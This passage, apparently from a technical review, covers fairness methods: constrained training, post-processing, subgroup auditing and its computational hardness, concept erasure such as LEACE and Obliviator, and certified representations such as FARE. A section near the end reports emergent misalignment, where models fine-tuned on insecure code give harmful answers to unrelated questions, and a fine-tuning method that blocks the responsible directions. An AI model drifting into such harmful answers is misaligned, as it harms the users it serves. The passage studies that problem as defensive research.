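The split helps because the second half of the data can influence the model only through the Lagrange multipliers, one per constraint. With m constraints and n examples in the second half, Cotter and colleagues proved that the gap on new data differs from the measured gap by at most about √(m·ln(1/ε)/n), where ε is the tolerance of the optimisation, ignoring constants and a term for the error probability. The bound does not depend on the size of the model. The reasoning is much the same as for a reused test that returns only a few yes-or-no results.

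The proof covers idealised algorithms, one of which needs a learner that always finds a near-optimal model. The simpler programs used in the experiments have no such guarantee. On three of the four real datasets, they satisfied the constraints better with the split than without it. On the fourth, a Google task of matching business listings, the violation was 7.2 points with the split and 7.3 without.

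The second half of the data was used in training, so a developer who wants a certificate needs a third set, like the one Cotter and colleagues used for their own results.

### Correcting a finished predictor

A developer can also leave the training alone and adjust the decisions afterward. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) adds a rule that uses only the finished model's output and the person's group, and changes some decisions, at random if necessary, until the error rates match across groups. This needs no access to the training process, but the lender has to know each applicant's group when it decides.

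Correcting a predictor after training can be far worse than constraining it during training. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) gives an example, shown here with one choice of numbers. Half of all applicants repay. Group membership matches repayment 95% of the time, and a payment record matches repayment 90% of the time. The record and the group are independent given whether a person repays.

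The most accurate yes/no model approves everyone in one group and refuses everyone in the other, because group membership is the better predictor whenever it disagrees with the payment record. A correction that uses only this model's output and the group therefore has no information beyond the group. To equalise the error rates, it has to ignore the group, which leaves it with 50% accuracy. A model that used only the payment record would have been 90% accurate and would have satisfied equalized odds exactly.

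The damage comes from information missing from the finished model's output. If the model outputs an accurate probability of repayment based on all the features, the correction can still recover the influence of the payment record, and the result is as accurate as the best fair model. In practice, nobody can learn such ideal probabilities from limited data. If the developer restricts the model to a single feature, training selects group membership, and even a probability score no longer helps.

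Woodworth and colleagues combine the two approaches, constraining the training on half the data and correcting the result on the other half. The constraint keeps useful information in the model. If the largest remaining difference in error rates is α, removing it adds at most α to the model's error. Constrained training alone can leave a gap that grows with the number of candidate models, and the correction fixes this. The combined method ensures a gap below α with as much data, up to a constant factor, as an auditor needs just to detect a gap of α. Both amounts are proportional to 1/(α²P), where P is the share of the rarest combination of group and outcome. However, they also proved that finding a nearly optimal fair linear classifier can take exponential time, under a standard assumption in complexity theory.

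### Fair to each group, unfair to their combinations

All these methods start from a list of groups. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, show what a short list can miss. In a population split evenly by race and, independently, by gender, a classifier accepts exactly the black men and the white women:

| Acceptance rate | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
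| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| All | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The classifier has perfect statistical parity by race and by gender, yet it rejects every black woman and every white man. If the true outcomes are decided by a coin toss unrelated to race or gender, it also has equal false positive rates by race and by gender.

A US court faced a similar problem in *DeGraffenreid v General Motors*, which Hsu, Huang and Juba (2024) recall in *Distribution-Specific Auditing for Subgroup Fairness*. Five Black women sued the company over its seniority system. The court refused to let them sue on behalf of Black women specifically, partly out of concern that protected classes would multiply.

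Eighteen yes/no attributes define 262,144 combinations. Computation is a bigger obstacle than data, because checking each combination in turn soon becomes impossible as attributes are added. An auditor also can't demand fairness for every conceivable set of people, because any imperfect model is unfair to the set of people it misjudges. Kearns and colleagues therefore fix a class of simple groups, such as everyone with a given combination of attributes, or everyone whose weighted sum of attributes exceeds a threshold.

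They call a classifier γ-fair if, for every group g in the class,

(share of the population in g) × |acceptance rate in g − overall acceptance rate| ≤ γ.

For false positives, the first factor is the share of people who are in g and have a negative outcome, and the second compares false positive rates. In the table, black women score ¼ × ½ = 0.125. The weighting by size reflects the difficulty of measuring rates in small groups, but it also gives large disparities in those groups low scores. If a lender approves 60% of applicants overall and refuses everyone in a group that makes up 1% of them, that group scores only 0.006.

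### Why auditing is as hard as learning

Kearns and colleagues proved that searching for an unfair group is computationally equivalent to *weak agnostic learning*. In agnostic learning, an algorithm receives labelled examples, with no assumption about where the labels come from, and looks for the rule in some class that predicts them best. In the weak version, if some rule in the class beats a coin toss by a given margin, the algorithm only has to find a rule that beats a coin toss by some smaller margin.

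To turn an audit into a learning problem, use the model's decisions as the labels and group membership as the rule. Suppose the model accepts half of all people, and accepts a share ½ + β of a group that makes up a share α of the population. Now guess that the model accepts everyone inside the group and rejects everyone outside it. This guess is right with probability

½ + 2αβ.

The guess beats a coin toss by twice the group's unfairness score. If β is negative, the opposite guess does equally well. In the table, guessing "rejected" for black women and "accepted" for everyone else is right 75% of the time, which is ½ + 2 × 0.125. An unfair group can therefore be turned into a rule that predicts the decisions, and vice versa.

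The theorem holds for any distribution of people and any class of groups that contains each group's complement. An efficient auditor for models that accept half of all people yields an efficient weak agnostic learner for the class, and vice versa. Each conversion loses some of the margin. The same holds for false positive rates, with the data restricted to people with negative outcomes.

Agnostic learning is hard in the worst case even for simple classes. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, there are distributions on which no polynomial-time auditor always succeeds, whether the groups are defined by combinations of attributes or by linear thresholds. But the equivalence between auditing and agnostic learning holds separately for each distribution, so a learning program that works well on a particular dataset also works as an auditor on that dataset.

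The theorem concerns learning the *groups*, not the audited model. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) compares auditing a model with learning it when the auditor chooses which cases to query. Knowing that two people get the same decision, without knowing which decision, can be enough to measure a gap. An auditor may therefore need to tell apart far fewer possible models than someone trying to copy the model.

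### A game between a Learner and an Auditor

Agarwal and colleagues' penalty player has to measure every gap in every round, which is impractical with a huge number of groups. Kearns and colleagues replace it with an Auditor that searches for the worst-treated group. The version they ran aims at equal false positive rates and works as follows:

1. The Learner starts with an arbitrary classifier and the Auditor with no penalties.
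2. In each round, the Learner takes the average of all past penalties and trains the classifier with the lowest error plus penalty. False positives now cost more in groups whose rate was too high, and less in groups whose rate was too low.
3. The Auditor takes an equal mixture of all past classifiers and searches for the group with the largest unfairness. If it exceeds γ, the Auditor puts a penalty of fixed size C on that group. Otherwise it adds none.
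4. After many rounds, the developer keeps the mixture and draws one classifier at random for each decision.

If both players always find the best move, the mixture approaches the most accurate γ-fair one. Kearns and colleagues proved a limit on the number of rounds needed only for a more complex version, in which the Learner adds random noise. For 1,994 records, a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, their formula gives a limit of about 6.6 million rounds.

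They tested it on Communities and Crime, a dataset of 1,994 US communities from the 1990s with 122 features each. The task was to predict which communities were in the top 30% for violent crime. The Learner used linear classifiers over all the features. The Auditor searched for groups defined by linear thresholds on 18 protected attributes, including the racial makeup of residents and police, and average incomes by race.

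Most runs had roughly settled after 8,000 rounds. At one end of the range, the error was about 12% with an unfairness of 0.025. A group would have that score if its low-crime members made up a quarter of all communities and its false positive rate were 10 points from the average. At the other end, the Auditor found no unfairness and the error was about 21%. Labelling every community low-crime gives an error of 30%, so removing all the unfairness that the Auditor could find halved the model's advantage over this rule.

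The theory does not explain how low the unfairness went. Even with perfect moves, the theorem's upper bound on unfairness is at least 1/C above γ. The experiment used C = 10 and values of γ up to 0.029, so this margin is at least 0.1, which is larger than any γ tested. The figures also come from the same 1,994 communities that the Learner trained on. Cotter and colleagues used this dataset too, with limits on the false positive rates of eight groups defined by racial composition. When they enforced the limits on the training data, their linear model met them on that data, but its worst violation on new communities was 2.2 points with one algorithm and 0.1 with another.

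### The limit that training and auditing share

The Auditor in this experiment was a linear regression, which is fast but can miss an unfair group. For example, if a classifier accepts only black men and white women in a perfectly balanced population, a linear regression of its decisions on race and gender gives both attributes a weight of zero, because neither predicts the decision alone. The regression therefore singles out no group, even though a linear threshold can define "black women". Random imbalances in a real sample might lead it to the right group, but this isn't guaranteed.

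Constrained training can only correct unfairness that its Auditor finds. It does not protect groups that fall outside the chosen class, that the search misses, or that are defined by an unrecorded attribute. A regulator who later examines the model with the same class of groups and the same search method will tend to miss the same groups, even on fresh data. Fresh data can reveal overfitting, but finding other groups requires a different search.

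If an auditor names a group that is treated unfairly, anyone can check the claim by measuring that group's rate on new people. But a heuristic search that finds no such group doesn't certify that none exists, because it could have missed one.

*Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (2025) searches groups defined by combinations of attributes rather than by linear thresholds, arguing that threshold-based groups are hard to interpret and poorly suited to real applications. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (2025) trains a model against a single *discriminator*, a second model that looks for differences between groups, however many groups there are. Training this way takes much less computation, but the developer still has to choose the groups in advance.

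### Where a complete search is possible

The hardness result concerns the worst distributions, so an auditor may do better with well-behaved data. Hsu, Huang and Juba assume that the protected attributes follow a standard normal (bell-shaped) distribution in d dimensions. They consider groups that lie on one side of a flat boundary through the centre, so each contains exactly half the population. With high probability, their algorithm finds one of these groups whose gap is within 2ε of the largest. For any fixed ε, the running time is polynomial in d, but the exponent grows as ε shrinks, so precise audits quickly become slow.

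An auditor can also check whether the data have the properties that such algorithms rely on. If they do and the search finds no large gap, Hsu and colleagues conclude that the auditor can guarantee fairness for this class of groups. This is a real certificate, but it is narrow because race and sex are not normally distributed and every group in the class contains half the population, which excludes minorities.

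The problem becomes hard again, even for normally distributed data, if the boundary can lie anywhere, which allows groups of other sizes. The proof uses a model that accepts and rejects people in narrow alternating stripes along a secret direction in the space of attributes, with a little noise. A boundary in the right place along that direction picks out an unfair group. To an auditor who does not know the direction, the decisions look like coin tosses, like those of the lender who used the thirtieth decimal of a score. Distinguishing the decisions from coin tosses would solve *learning with errors*, a problem that cryptographers believe is hard. If they are right, no polynomial-time auditor can even reliably tell whether an unfair group exists.

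*Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) extends these hardness results to the groups that contain half the population. This suggests that the heavy computation required for a precise audit is not just due to a weakness of the current algorithm.

Another approach is to run the search with a general-purpose optimisation solver, which has no guaranteed speed but often works well in practice. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) applies such solvers to groups like white women over 60. An exhaustive search that found no unfair group would amount to a proof for the data at hand. However, Hsu and colleagues warn that commercial solvers get some of their speed from rounding and complicated shortcuts, and can wrongly report that no solution exists.

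## Erasing a concept from a model's internal representations

A fairness constraint limits the gaps in one model's decisions. But developers also reuse and share representations, often without knowing what decisions will be based on them. A hospital might publish the numbers that a network computes from its X-rays, and a lender might use one summary of an applicant for loans, credit limits and marketing. If a representation carries no information about ethnicity, no decision computed from it alone can correlate with ethnicity. *Concept erasure* tries to produce such a representation by changing either how the network is trained or the numbers it computes after training.

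### Training against an adversary

Adversarial training uses three networks. An encoder h turns the input x into a representation, a classifier c predicts the task label y from it, and an *adversary*, adv, predicts the protected attribute z from it. Elazar and Goldberg trained all three together on tweets, with two objectives:

- The adversary minimises L(adv(h(x)), z).
- The encoder and the classifier minimise L(c(h(x)), y) − λ·L(adv(h(x)), z).

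Here L is cross-entropy, a loss that penalises confident mistakes most heavily, and λ weights erasure relative to the task. The minus sign means that the encoder's objective improves when the adversary does worse.

A *gradient-reversal layer* lets a single optimisation program train for both objectives. Training computes how the loss would change with each weight (the gradient) by working backwards through the network. The reversal layer sits between the encoder and the adversary, where it leaves the representation unchanged on the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −λ on the backward pass. The same update therefore improves the adversary and changes the encoder so that z becomes harder to predict.

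Adversarial training made race harder to recover from the encoder but did not erase it. On a network trained to judge sentiment, the adversary predicted race with 49.0% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a fresh classifier with the same architecture on the same tweets. It predicted race with 56.0% accuracy, and with 59.7% accuracy on tweets not used in the adversarial training. On a network trained to detect whether a tweet mentions another user, a fresh classifier reached 63.1%. Without adversarial training, the figures were 64.5% for the sentiment network and 71.5% for the mention network, so the procedure removed about three fifths of the excess over chance in the first and two fifths in the second.

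An adversary can fail while the information survives. Suppose the encoder stores race as the sign of a number, and the adversary has learned that positive means group A. If the encoder flips the sign, the adversary's accuracy drops from 100% to zero, but the representation contains as much information about race as before, and a new classifier would need only a few examples to learn the new rule. Real encoders change in subtler ways, but the problem is the same. Guardedness requires the *best* classifier of a given kind to fail on the finished representation, while a training log records only how one classifier performed as the representation kept changing.

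Fresh classifiers could recover the protected attributes even from the tweets the encoder was trained on. When they were trained on 90% of those tweets and tested on the other 10%, their accuracy was 58% to 64%, depending on the task and attribute. Overfitting therefore does not explain the gap, because if the encoder had hidden the attributes only on its training tweets, the classifiers would have failed on those tweets.

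Elazar and Goldberg also tried larger adversaries, heavier penalties and several adversaries at once. Five adversaries reduced the recovery of race from the sentiment network to 54.8%, but with ten the network could no longer learn its main task. No setting removed all of the unwanted information. They advise developers never to trust the adversary's score and to check with a separately trained classifier, preferably on unseen data. Even this check cannot certify that the information is gone, because a different kind of classifier might still recover it.

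### Erasure by formula

If the observers are linear, there is an exact test of whether erasure has succeeded. Let X be the representation and Z the class to hide, such as group A or B. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that these conditions are equivalent:

1. Every class has the same mean representation: E[X | Z = i] = E[X] for every class i.
2. Every coordinate of X has zero covariance with every class label.
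3. For every convex loss, no linear predictor b + AX of the class has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess.

A loss is *convex* if the loss of an average of predictions is never more than the average of their losses. Cross-entropy and squared error are convex, but the share of wrong answers is not.

The main step is from equal means to useless predictors. For people in class i, convexity (in the form of Jensen's inequality) gives

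E[L(b + AX, i) | Z = i] ≥ L(b + A·E[X | Z = i], i) = L(b + A·E[X], i).

The equality holds because the class means are the same. The last expression is the loss from always predicting b + A·E[X]. Averaging over the classes shows that this constant prediction does at least as well as the linear predictor, whatever b and A are.

For the converse, take two classes and logistic regression, the standard linear classifier trained with cross-entropy. Start from the best constant guess, which is p, the share of people in class 1. The derivative of the expected loss with respect to the weights A is then

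−Cov(X, Z) = −p(1 − p)·(E[X | Z = 1] − E[X | Z = 0]).

If the class means differ, this is not zero, so a small change in the weights lowers the loss below that of the constant guess. The same equation shows that the class means are equal exactly when the covariance is zero.

Many transformations make the class means equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the representation least, in mean squared distance, among all maps that consist of a matrix multiplication and a shift:

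r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[X]).

W is a *whitening* matrix, which rescales the data so that they vary equally in all directions and no two directions correlate. P keeps only the directions that covary with the class, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. The formula thus isolates the part of x that carries linear information about the class and subtracts it. With two classes and an invertible covariance matrix Σ, it simplifies to

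r(x) = x − δ·s(x), where s(x) = δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − E[X]) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

and δ is the difference between the two class means. The average of the score s(x) is exactly 1 higher in one class than in the other, so subtracting δ times the score closes the gap.

Suppose a representation consists of two numbers with variances 2 and 1 and covariance 1, and the class means differ only in the first number. Replacing the first number with its overall average makes the class means equal, with a mean squared change of 2. LEACE instead replaces it with its best linear prediction from the second number, with a mean squared change of 1. This keeps the part of the first number that the second linearly predicts, and the class means are still equal because the second number has the same mean in both classes.

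In practice, a developer estimates the means and covariances from a sample, so the guarantee is exact for that sample and approximate for other data.

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on BERT's representations of short biographies labelled by profession and gender. After erasure, logistic regression could no longer predict gender better than chance. The accuracy of a profession classifier trained on the original representations fell only from 79.3% to 77.3% on the erased ones. The typical gap between its true positive rates for women and men in the same profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose to 0.158 when they retrained the classifier on the erased representations. LEACE equalises the averages over all women and all men, but not necessarily the averages within each profession, where this gap is measured.

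Later layers can rebuild a concept erased at one layer, so Belrose and colleagues propose *concept scrubbing*, which applies LEACE at every layer. It works from the first layer to the last and fits each eraser to representations that the earlier erasers have changed. Fitting all the erasers to the original network could leave some of the concept behind, because each edit alters the input to later layers.

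Scrubbing part-of-speech information from LLaMA 7B, a language model from Meta, raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. An older eraser that ignores correlations between features raised the loss to 3.24. Both erasers achieve linear guardedness, meaning that no linear classifier can recover the erased concept, so the additional loss presumably comes from damage to other information.

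### What a linear guarantee leaves open

A representation made of a single number shows the limits of this guarantee. In class 0 the number is −1 or 1, each half the time. In class 1 it is −2 or 2, each half the time. The classes are equally common and both have mean 0, so LEACE changes nothing. Logistic regression gives every example a 50% chance of being in class 1, because assigning higher probabilities to higher numbers would increase the loss at −2 more than it reduced the loss at 2.

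But the rule "class 1 if the number is above 1.5" is 75% accurate, wrong only for −2, and the absolute value determines the class exactly.

The absolute value succeeds because it is not linear. The threshold rule is linear, but its accuracy is not a convex loss, so the theorem does not limit it. Loan decisions usually apply a threshold to a score, and a lender that approved everyone above 1.5 would approve half of class 1 and nobody in class 0. Belrose and colleagues list statistical parity for linear classifiers as another condition equivalent to equal means. In this example, parity holds for the average score but not for the approvals.

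Ravfogel and colleagues give a second definition of guardedness, based on accuracy, that does cover thresholds. If the two groups are equal in size and no linear threshold predicts group membership with accuracy above ½ + ε, then the groups' approval rates under any linear yes/no decision differ by at most 2ε. To see why, suppose the rates differ by g. Guessing each person's group from the decision they received would then be right with probability ½ + g/2, so g cannot exceed 2ε. In the one-number example, ε is ¼ and the gap is ½, which equals the limit. Their theorem that a yes/no output cannot leak a guarded attribute also assumes guardedness against thresholds, which LEACE does not provide.

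A linear classifier with more than two outputs can leak the concept completely, as the lender's did with four loan products. In the one-number example, three outputs are enough, with scores −x − 1.5, 0 and x − 1.5. The classifier picks the output with the highest score, which is the first for −2, the second for −1 and 1, and the third for 2, so the output reveals the class. Each score is linear and has the same average in both classes, but choosing the highest one is a nonlinear step, and that step causes the leak. Ravfogel and colleagues proved more generally that if a concept is constant within each of the regions formed by several flat boundaries, some multiclass linear model reveals it almost completely, even if the representation is linearly guarded.

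They also tried this on the biographies. After they applied RLACE, another linear eraser, linear classifiers predicted gender at most two points better than always guessing the more common gender. They then trained classifiers to reveal gender through outputs that didn't have to correspond to any particular label, and four to eight outputs were enough to recover it. Few developers would build such a classifier by accident. Ordinary yes/no classifiers, trained to tell one profession from another, revealed far less about gender.

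### Erasing what nonlinear observers can find

To prevent every possible observer from recovering the concept, the representation must have the same distribution in every class, not just the same mean. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no efficient method can achieve this in general without destroying useful information, unless the developer knows in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, the representation could contain the concept in encrypted form, like the secret stripes that defeat a fairness auditor. Nonlinear erasure methods are designed for less adversarial data.

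One option is to keep only the part of the representation in which the classes look alike. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) trains a projection onto a smaller space where the distributions of the classes match as closely as possible. Projecting onto fewer dimensions removes more of the concept but also more of the other information in the representation. Since an approximate match does not guarantee equal means, one version of the method applies a form of LEACE first.

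Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, reduce a measure of dependence called the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). For n people, a common estimate is

HSIC = trace(KHLH) / n².

K is a table of how similar each pair of representations is, L is a table of how similar each pair's class labels are, and H subtracts averages. The result is large if people with similar representations tend to belong to the same class. With a suitable measure of similarity, its value over the whole population is zero only if the representation and the class are independent.

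Some earlier methods also used such similarity measures, but they mapped the representations into a richer space and erased the concept linearly there. This protects against linear observers in that space but not nonlinear ones. Akbari and colleagues' method, Obliviator, instead trains an encoder to lower the HSIC between its output and the concept while keeping the output dependent on the original representation and on the task labels, if these are available. After each round, it rearranges the output to make the useful information easier to preserve in the next round.

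Obliviator was tested on the biographies and on two tasks with tweets, using the most successful of several nonlinear probes. With versions of BERT fine-tuned for each task, the probe could still predict the protected attribute 12 to 14 points better than a constant guess after the best earlier methods were applied. With the standard BERT and no task labels, the gap was 8 to 12 points. Obliviator brought the gap close to zero in every case.

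Erasing a concept can greatly reduce accuracy on other tasks. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) compared methods after each had erased enough gender information from BERT's representations that a probe predicted gender with about 56% accuracy, against 54% for a constant guess. With the Obliviator method, accuracy at predicting profession fell from about 80% before erasure to about 61% if the method used the profession labels and 56% if it did not.

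The accuracy lost by erasing a concept depends on the model. With DeepSeek-LLM, a larger language model, and access to the profession labels, Akbari and colleagues removed gender with only a mild loss of accuracy. They infer that much of the loss comes from how a particular model stores gender and profession, not necessarily from a real-world link between them. Skewed data also increase the loss. When they sampled tweets so that 80% of the happy ones and 20% of the sad ones were in African-American English, removing race reduced accuracy in predicting sentiment more than it did with less skewed data.

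Simai and colleagues reduced this drawback with a different design. Their encoder turns X into an erased representation Z, and a decoder reconstructs X from Z and the concept C. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the HSIC between Z and C. Because the decoder receives C separately, Z only has to contain the other information required to reconstruct X.

They also prove that the ideal version of this loses nothing unnecessarily. Let I(X; Z) be the information that Z carries about X, and H(X | C) the uncertainty about X that remains once C is known. If Z is independent of C, then

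I(X; Z) = H(X | C) − H(X | Z, C).

With perfect reconstruction, Z and C together determine X, so the last term is zero. The information in Z is then H(X | C), the maximum for any function of X that is independent of C.

The theorem *assumes* that Z is independent of C. It shows that a representation that meets the two conditions retains as much as possible, but not that training will produce one. Simai and colleagues say this explicitly. The setting also assumes that everything worth keeping is already independent of the concept.

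In their experiments, a neural-network probe again predicted gender with about 56% accuracy, but profession accuracy was about 74%, well above Obliviator's. They report the best of five training runs for every method, so the absolute figures are better than a typical run would give.

They also tested for remaining dependence with a permutation test at the 5% level on held-out tweets. On samples of 1,000 tweets, the test never detected dependence between the erased representation and race in 20 attempts. On samples of 5,000, it detected dependence 13 times out of 20 for one task and 10 out of 20 for the other. A truly independent representation would be expected to produce only one false alarm in 20, so the test missed the dependence at 1,000 tweets because it had too little data. The choice of probe also mattered. On one of the tweet tasks, a neural network recovered race with 52.9% accuracy,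 while a simple method that looks up the most similar examples reached 57.3%.

The assumption that the concept is independent of everything else will often be false. Simai and colleagues studied short text openings for a language model to continue and found that an opening's topic alone predicted whether it was toxic with 71.4% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Removing every trace of toxicity would therefore mean removing some information about the topic. When they increased this kind of overlap in simulated data, the probe stayed at chance, but the erased representation lost more and more of the information that overlapped with the concept.

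### Leakage among people with the same outcome

A representation that predicts the task will also reveal anything that correlates with the task. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what people could infer from the task label alone from what the representation reveals beyond it. The study uses 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The authorised task is to detect a collapsed lung, and the sensitive attribute is whether the patient has a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. About 88% of patients with a tube have a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without one.

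Suppose a score averages 1 for patients with a collapsed lung and 0 for the rest, whether or not they have a tube, so it carries no information about tubes beyond the diagnosis. Its average is still 0.88 among patients with a tube and 0.11 among the others, and LEACE requires these averages to be equal. After LEACE, a linear score must therefore either stop separating the diagnoses or have different averages for patients with the same diagnosis depending on whether they have a tube.

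The general argument splits the covariance between the representation X and the attribute Z:

Cov(X, Z) = (1 − q)c₀ + qc₁ + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀).

q is the share of patients with a collapsed lung, and the subscripts 1 and 0 mark patients with and without one. Within each diagnosis, c is the covariance between X and Z, ρ is the share of patients with a tube, and μ is the mean representation. LEACE makes the left side zero. If tubes are more common with one diagnosis and the representation still separates the diagnoses linearly, the last term is not zero. At least one of c₀ and c₁ must then be nonzero to cancel it, so some linear information about tubes remains among patients with the same diagnosis. Statistical parity, which compares whole groups, conflicts with equalized odds, which compares people with the same outcome, for the same reason.

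He and colleagues propose a variant, task-conditional LEACE, which removes c₀ and c₁ and leaves the last term unchanged. Fitting it requires both labels, but the hospital can then apply the same formula to every image without knowing the diagnosis.

They measured both erasers by the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These are the results for RAD-DINO, a network trained on chest X-rays:

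| | Original | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube, all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Chest tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

After LEACE, an attacker who knew the diagnosis could still use the X-ray representations to predict which patients had a tube, with a score of 0.771. Two common audits missed this, and their results suggested that the representations revealed nothing about tubes beyond what the diagnosis does. A linear probe for tubes scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser, as the theorem guarantees. The best attack on new patients scored 0.804, below the 0.886 that anyone could reach from the diagnosis alone.

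Task-conditional LEACE did about as well against that attacker and preserved much more of the linear diagnosis. Both methods failed against nonlinear attackers, which they aren't designed to stop. The estimates for patients without a collapsed lung are uncertain because each test set contained only 34 such patients with a tube.

In a follow-up, He and colleagues fitted the erasers to the released images themselves to separate the linear leak from sampling error. A linear attacker given the diagnosis scored 0.564 and 0.530 for the two diagnoses after LEACE, and 0.502 and 0.483, close to chance, after the task-conditional version. They also tested a method designed to remove patient characteristics from medical representations. This method subtracts the overall difference between patients with and without a tube. It made tubes easier for a neural network to detect among patients with the same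 diagnosis, raising the score by 0.07 to 0.14.

He and colleagues repeated the study with 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of celebrities, such as smiling and high cheekbones. After LEACE, attackers who knew one attribute could still predict the other with average scores of 0.86 to 0.90, depending on the network. Most of this information was nonlinear. The task-conditional version preserved more of the task mainly where the two attributes were strongly associated. Across all 85 pairs, its advantage did not pass the statistical test they had fixed in advance.

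### Blocking a concept while the model learns

The erasers above edit finished representations. A developer can also apply an eraser during training, so that the model learns its task without the concept. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (Casademunt, Juang and colleagues, 2025) does this to address a problem with fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a language model to a particular task. A model fine-tuned on a narrow task can pick up unwanted behaviour elsewhere. For example, models fine-tuned to write insecure code can start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called *emergent misalignment*.

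The developer first uses interpretability tools to look for directions in the model's representations that correspond to unwanted concepts. During fine-tuning, the method removes each of these directions from the representation h. For a direction v of length 1, it replaces h with

h′ = h − v(vᵀh).

Later layers then receive no component along v. The gradient passed back to earlier layers has no component along v either, because changing h in that direction does not change h′. Fine-tuning therefore cannot lower the loss by strengthening the concept along v at that layer. In the experiments on emergent misalignment, this cut the number of misaligned answers about tenfold, with no change to the training data and no loss of performance on the fine-tuning task.

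The method needs no examples of the situations in which the unwanted behaviour would appear, but it depends on finding the right directions. The model could learn the same behaviour through a direction that the developer did not block. Belrose and colleagues raised a similar concern when they suggested building concept scrubbing into training, noting that the optimisation might get around the constraint by encoding the concept nonlinearly. A probe along the blocked direction would therefore be a poor final test, because the projection shielded that direction from training. Testing the model's answers to new questions with the projection switched off is more informative.

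## Training a model so that its independence can be proved

If a probe fails to recover a concept, a better probe might still succeed. For most neural networks, nobody can calculate how well the best possible probe would do. Before training, a developer who wants a proof can choose a model simple enough for an auditor to calculate the best probe's accuracy, or to bound every output the model can produce.

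### A representation with only a few values

*FARE* (Fairness with Restricted Encoders), by Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2023), uses an encoder that sorts every input into one of k cells and gives everyone in a cell the same representation. Other people can train any classifier on these representations, but it can't tell apart two people in the same cell. This sets an upper limit on how unequally it can treat two groups.

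As with linear guardedness, the ceiling comes from using a classifier's decisions to guess people's groups. Suppose it approves a share a of group A and a share b of group B, and guess "A" for everyone approved and "B" for everyone refused. The *balanced accuracy* of these guesses, which is the average of their accuracy in the two groups, is

½·(a + (1 − b)) = ½ + ½·(a − b).

If b is larger than a, reverse the guesses. Since no adversary does better than the best one, h*, every classifier satisfies

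|a − b| ≤ 2·BA(h*) − 1,

where BA is balanced accuracy. With cells, the best adversary is easy to find. In each cell, it guesses whichever group has the larger share of its own members there.

Suppose group A has 60% of its members in the first of two cells, while group B is split evenly. The best adversary predicts "A" in the first cell and "B" in the second, which is right for 60% of group A and 50% of group B. Its balanced accuracy is 0.55, so the ceiling is 2 × 0.55 − 1 = 0.10. A lender that approved only the first cell would reach this ceiling, with approval rates of 60% for group A and 50% for group B.

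These shares are estimates from a sample, so the certificate has to allow for error. Jovanović and colleagues divide a 5% chance of error among three bounds and use a different part of the data for each:

1. The training data give a bound on how common each group is in the population.
2. The validation data, which play no part in building the encoder, give a bound on each cell's mix of groups. The permitted error is divided among the cells.
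3. The test data give a bound on the average over cells, weighted by how common each cell is.

The ceiling rises from 0.10 to about 0.17 if the two groups in the example are equally large, each part of the data contains 10,000 people, and the three bounds share the error equally. Using more cells preserves more information about each person but loosens the bounds, because each cell contains fewer people.

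An ordinary neural encoder rules out this calculation because it can give almost every applicant a different list of numbers. Each list then appears about once in the data, too rarely to estimate which group is more likely to produce it. Training an adversary does not solve the problem, because a stronger one might exist.

FARE builds its cells with a decision tree, which repeatedly splits people by one feature at a time, such as age above or below 24. It chooses the splits that minimise

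(1 − γ)·Gini(outcome) + γ·(½ − Gini(group)), where Gini = 2p(1 − p)

and p is the share of people in a cell with the outcome, or in one of the groups. The first term is small when nearly everyone in a cell has the same outcome, and the second when the groups are evenly mixed. The weight γ sets the balance between accuracy and fairness. The cells are easy to read. In one six-cell tree for predicting income in the United States, a single cell held everyone over 24 with at least a bachelor's degree and a job in management, business or science.

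At its most accurate, FARE came within 1.5 percentage points of the accuracy of a classifier trained on the original data. The certified ceilings were often much higher than the measured gaps. On health records with age as the protected attribute, one classifier had a gap of 26.2 points and a certified ceiling of 39.1. Jovanović and colleagues then trained 24 more classifiers on the same representations, half of them to be as unfair as possible. Some had larger gaps than the first, but none exceeded the ceiling. When they reused representations of this kind for five other prediction tasks, the ceilings ranged from 12 to 73 points, the highest of which would be too loose to reassure most regulators.

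The certificate also covers only decisions based on the cell alone. If a lender combines the cell with an applicant's postcode, the ceiling no longer applies.

### An algorithm that may return nothing

FARE reports whatever ceiling the data support, but a lender often starts with a limit that it has to meet. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, designed a framework for this case. They call the algorithms *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user chooses a measure g that is positive when a model behaves unacceptably, and a permitted error probability δ. The algorithm a, trained on data D, then has to satisfy

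Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

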